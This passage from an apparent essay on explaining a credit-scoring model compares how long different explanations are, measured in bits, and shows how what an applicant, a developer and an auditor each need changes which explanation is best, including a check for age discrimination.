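An explanation for the applicant is complete soonest under American law. The 20-bit rule adds that either factor alone is enough for a refusal, so the applicant can work out that both have to change. Including the scores would make the explanation longer without improving any prediction about the decision.

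The developer wants the scores themselves. The weighted sum with an interaction term for income and debt gives all eight exactly. If each number takes 8 bits and we ignore everything else, its five numbers take 40 bits, compared with 64 for a list of the eight scores. Without that term, the sum has only four numbers, but recovering the exact scores takes a fifth number for the size of the error and one bit per form for its direction, so the description is longer even for a single form. The developer may still have to continue if the task is to make the model less sensitive to credit history, because the formula doesn't show which part of the program to change.

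The auditor's purpose may require less than an exact account, even when that account is much the shorter one, as it is with 2,000 files (200 bits against 958). Suppose the lending rules forbid any use of age, and the auditor finds that the model rejects one application and approves another that differs only in the applicant's age. The auditor can report the violation at once, without an exact account of the model. If no such pair turns up, even the 200-bit account may not be enough, because the auditor might also need data about the applicants.

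When the rules disagree, it seems best to start from the purpose, because the other two can't work without it. The purpose determines which outputs the explanation has to predict, how large an error matters and how many cases to count. The law then sets a minimum for what the lender must disclose, so the lender can't leave a principal reason off the notice even if the shorter version is within tolerance.
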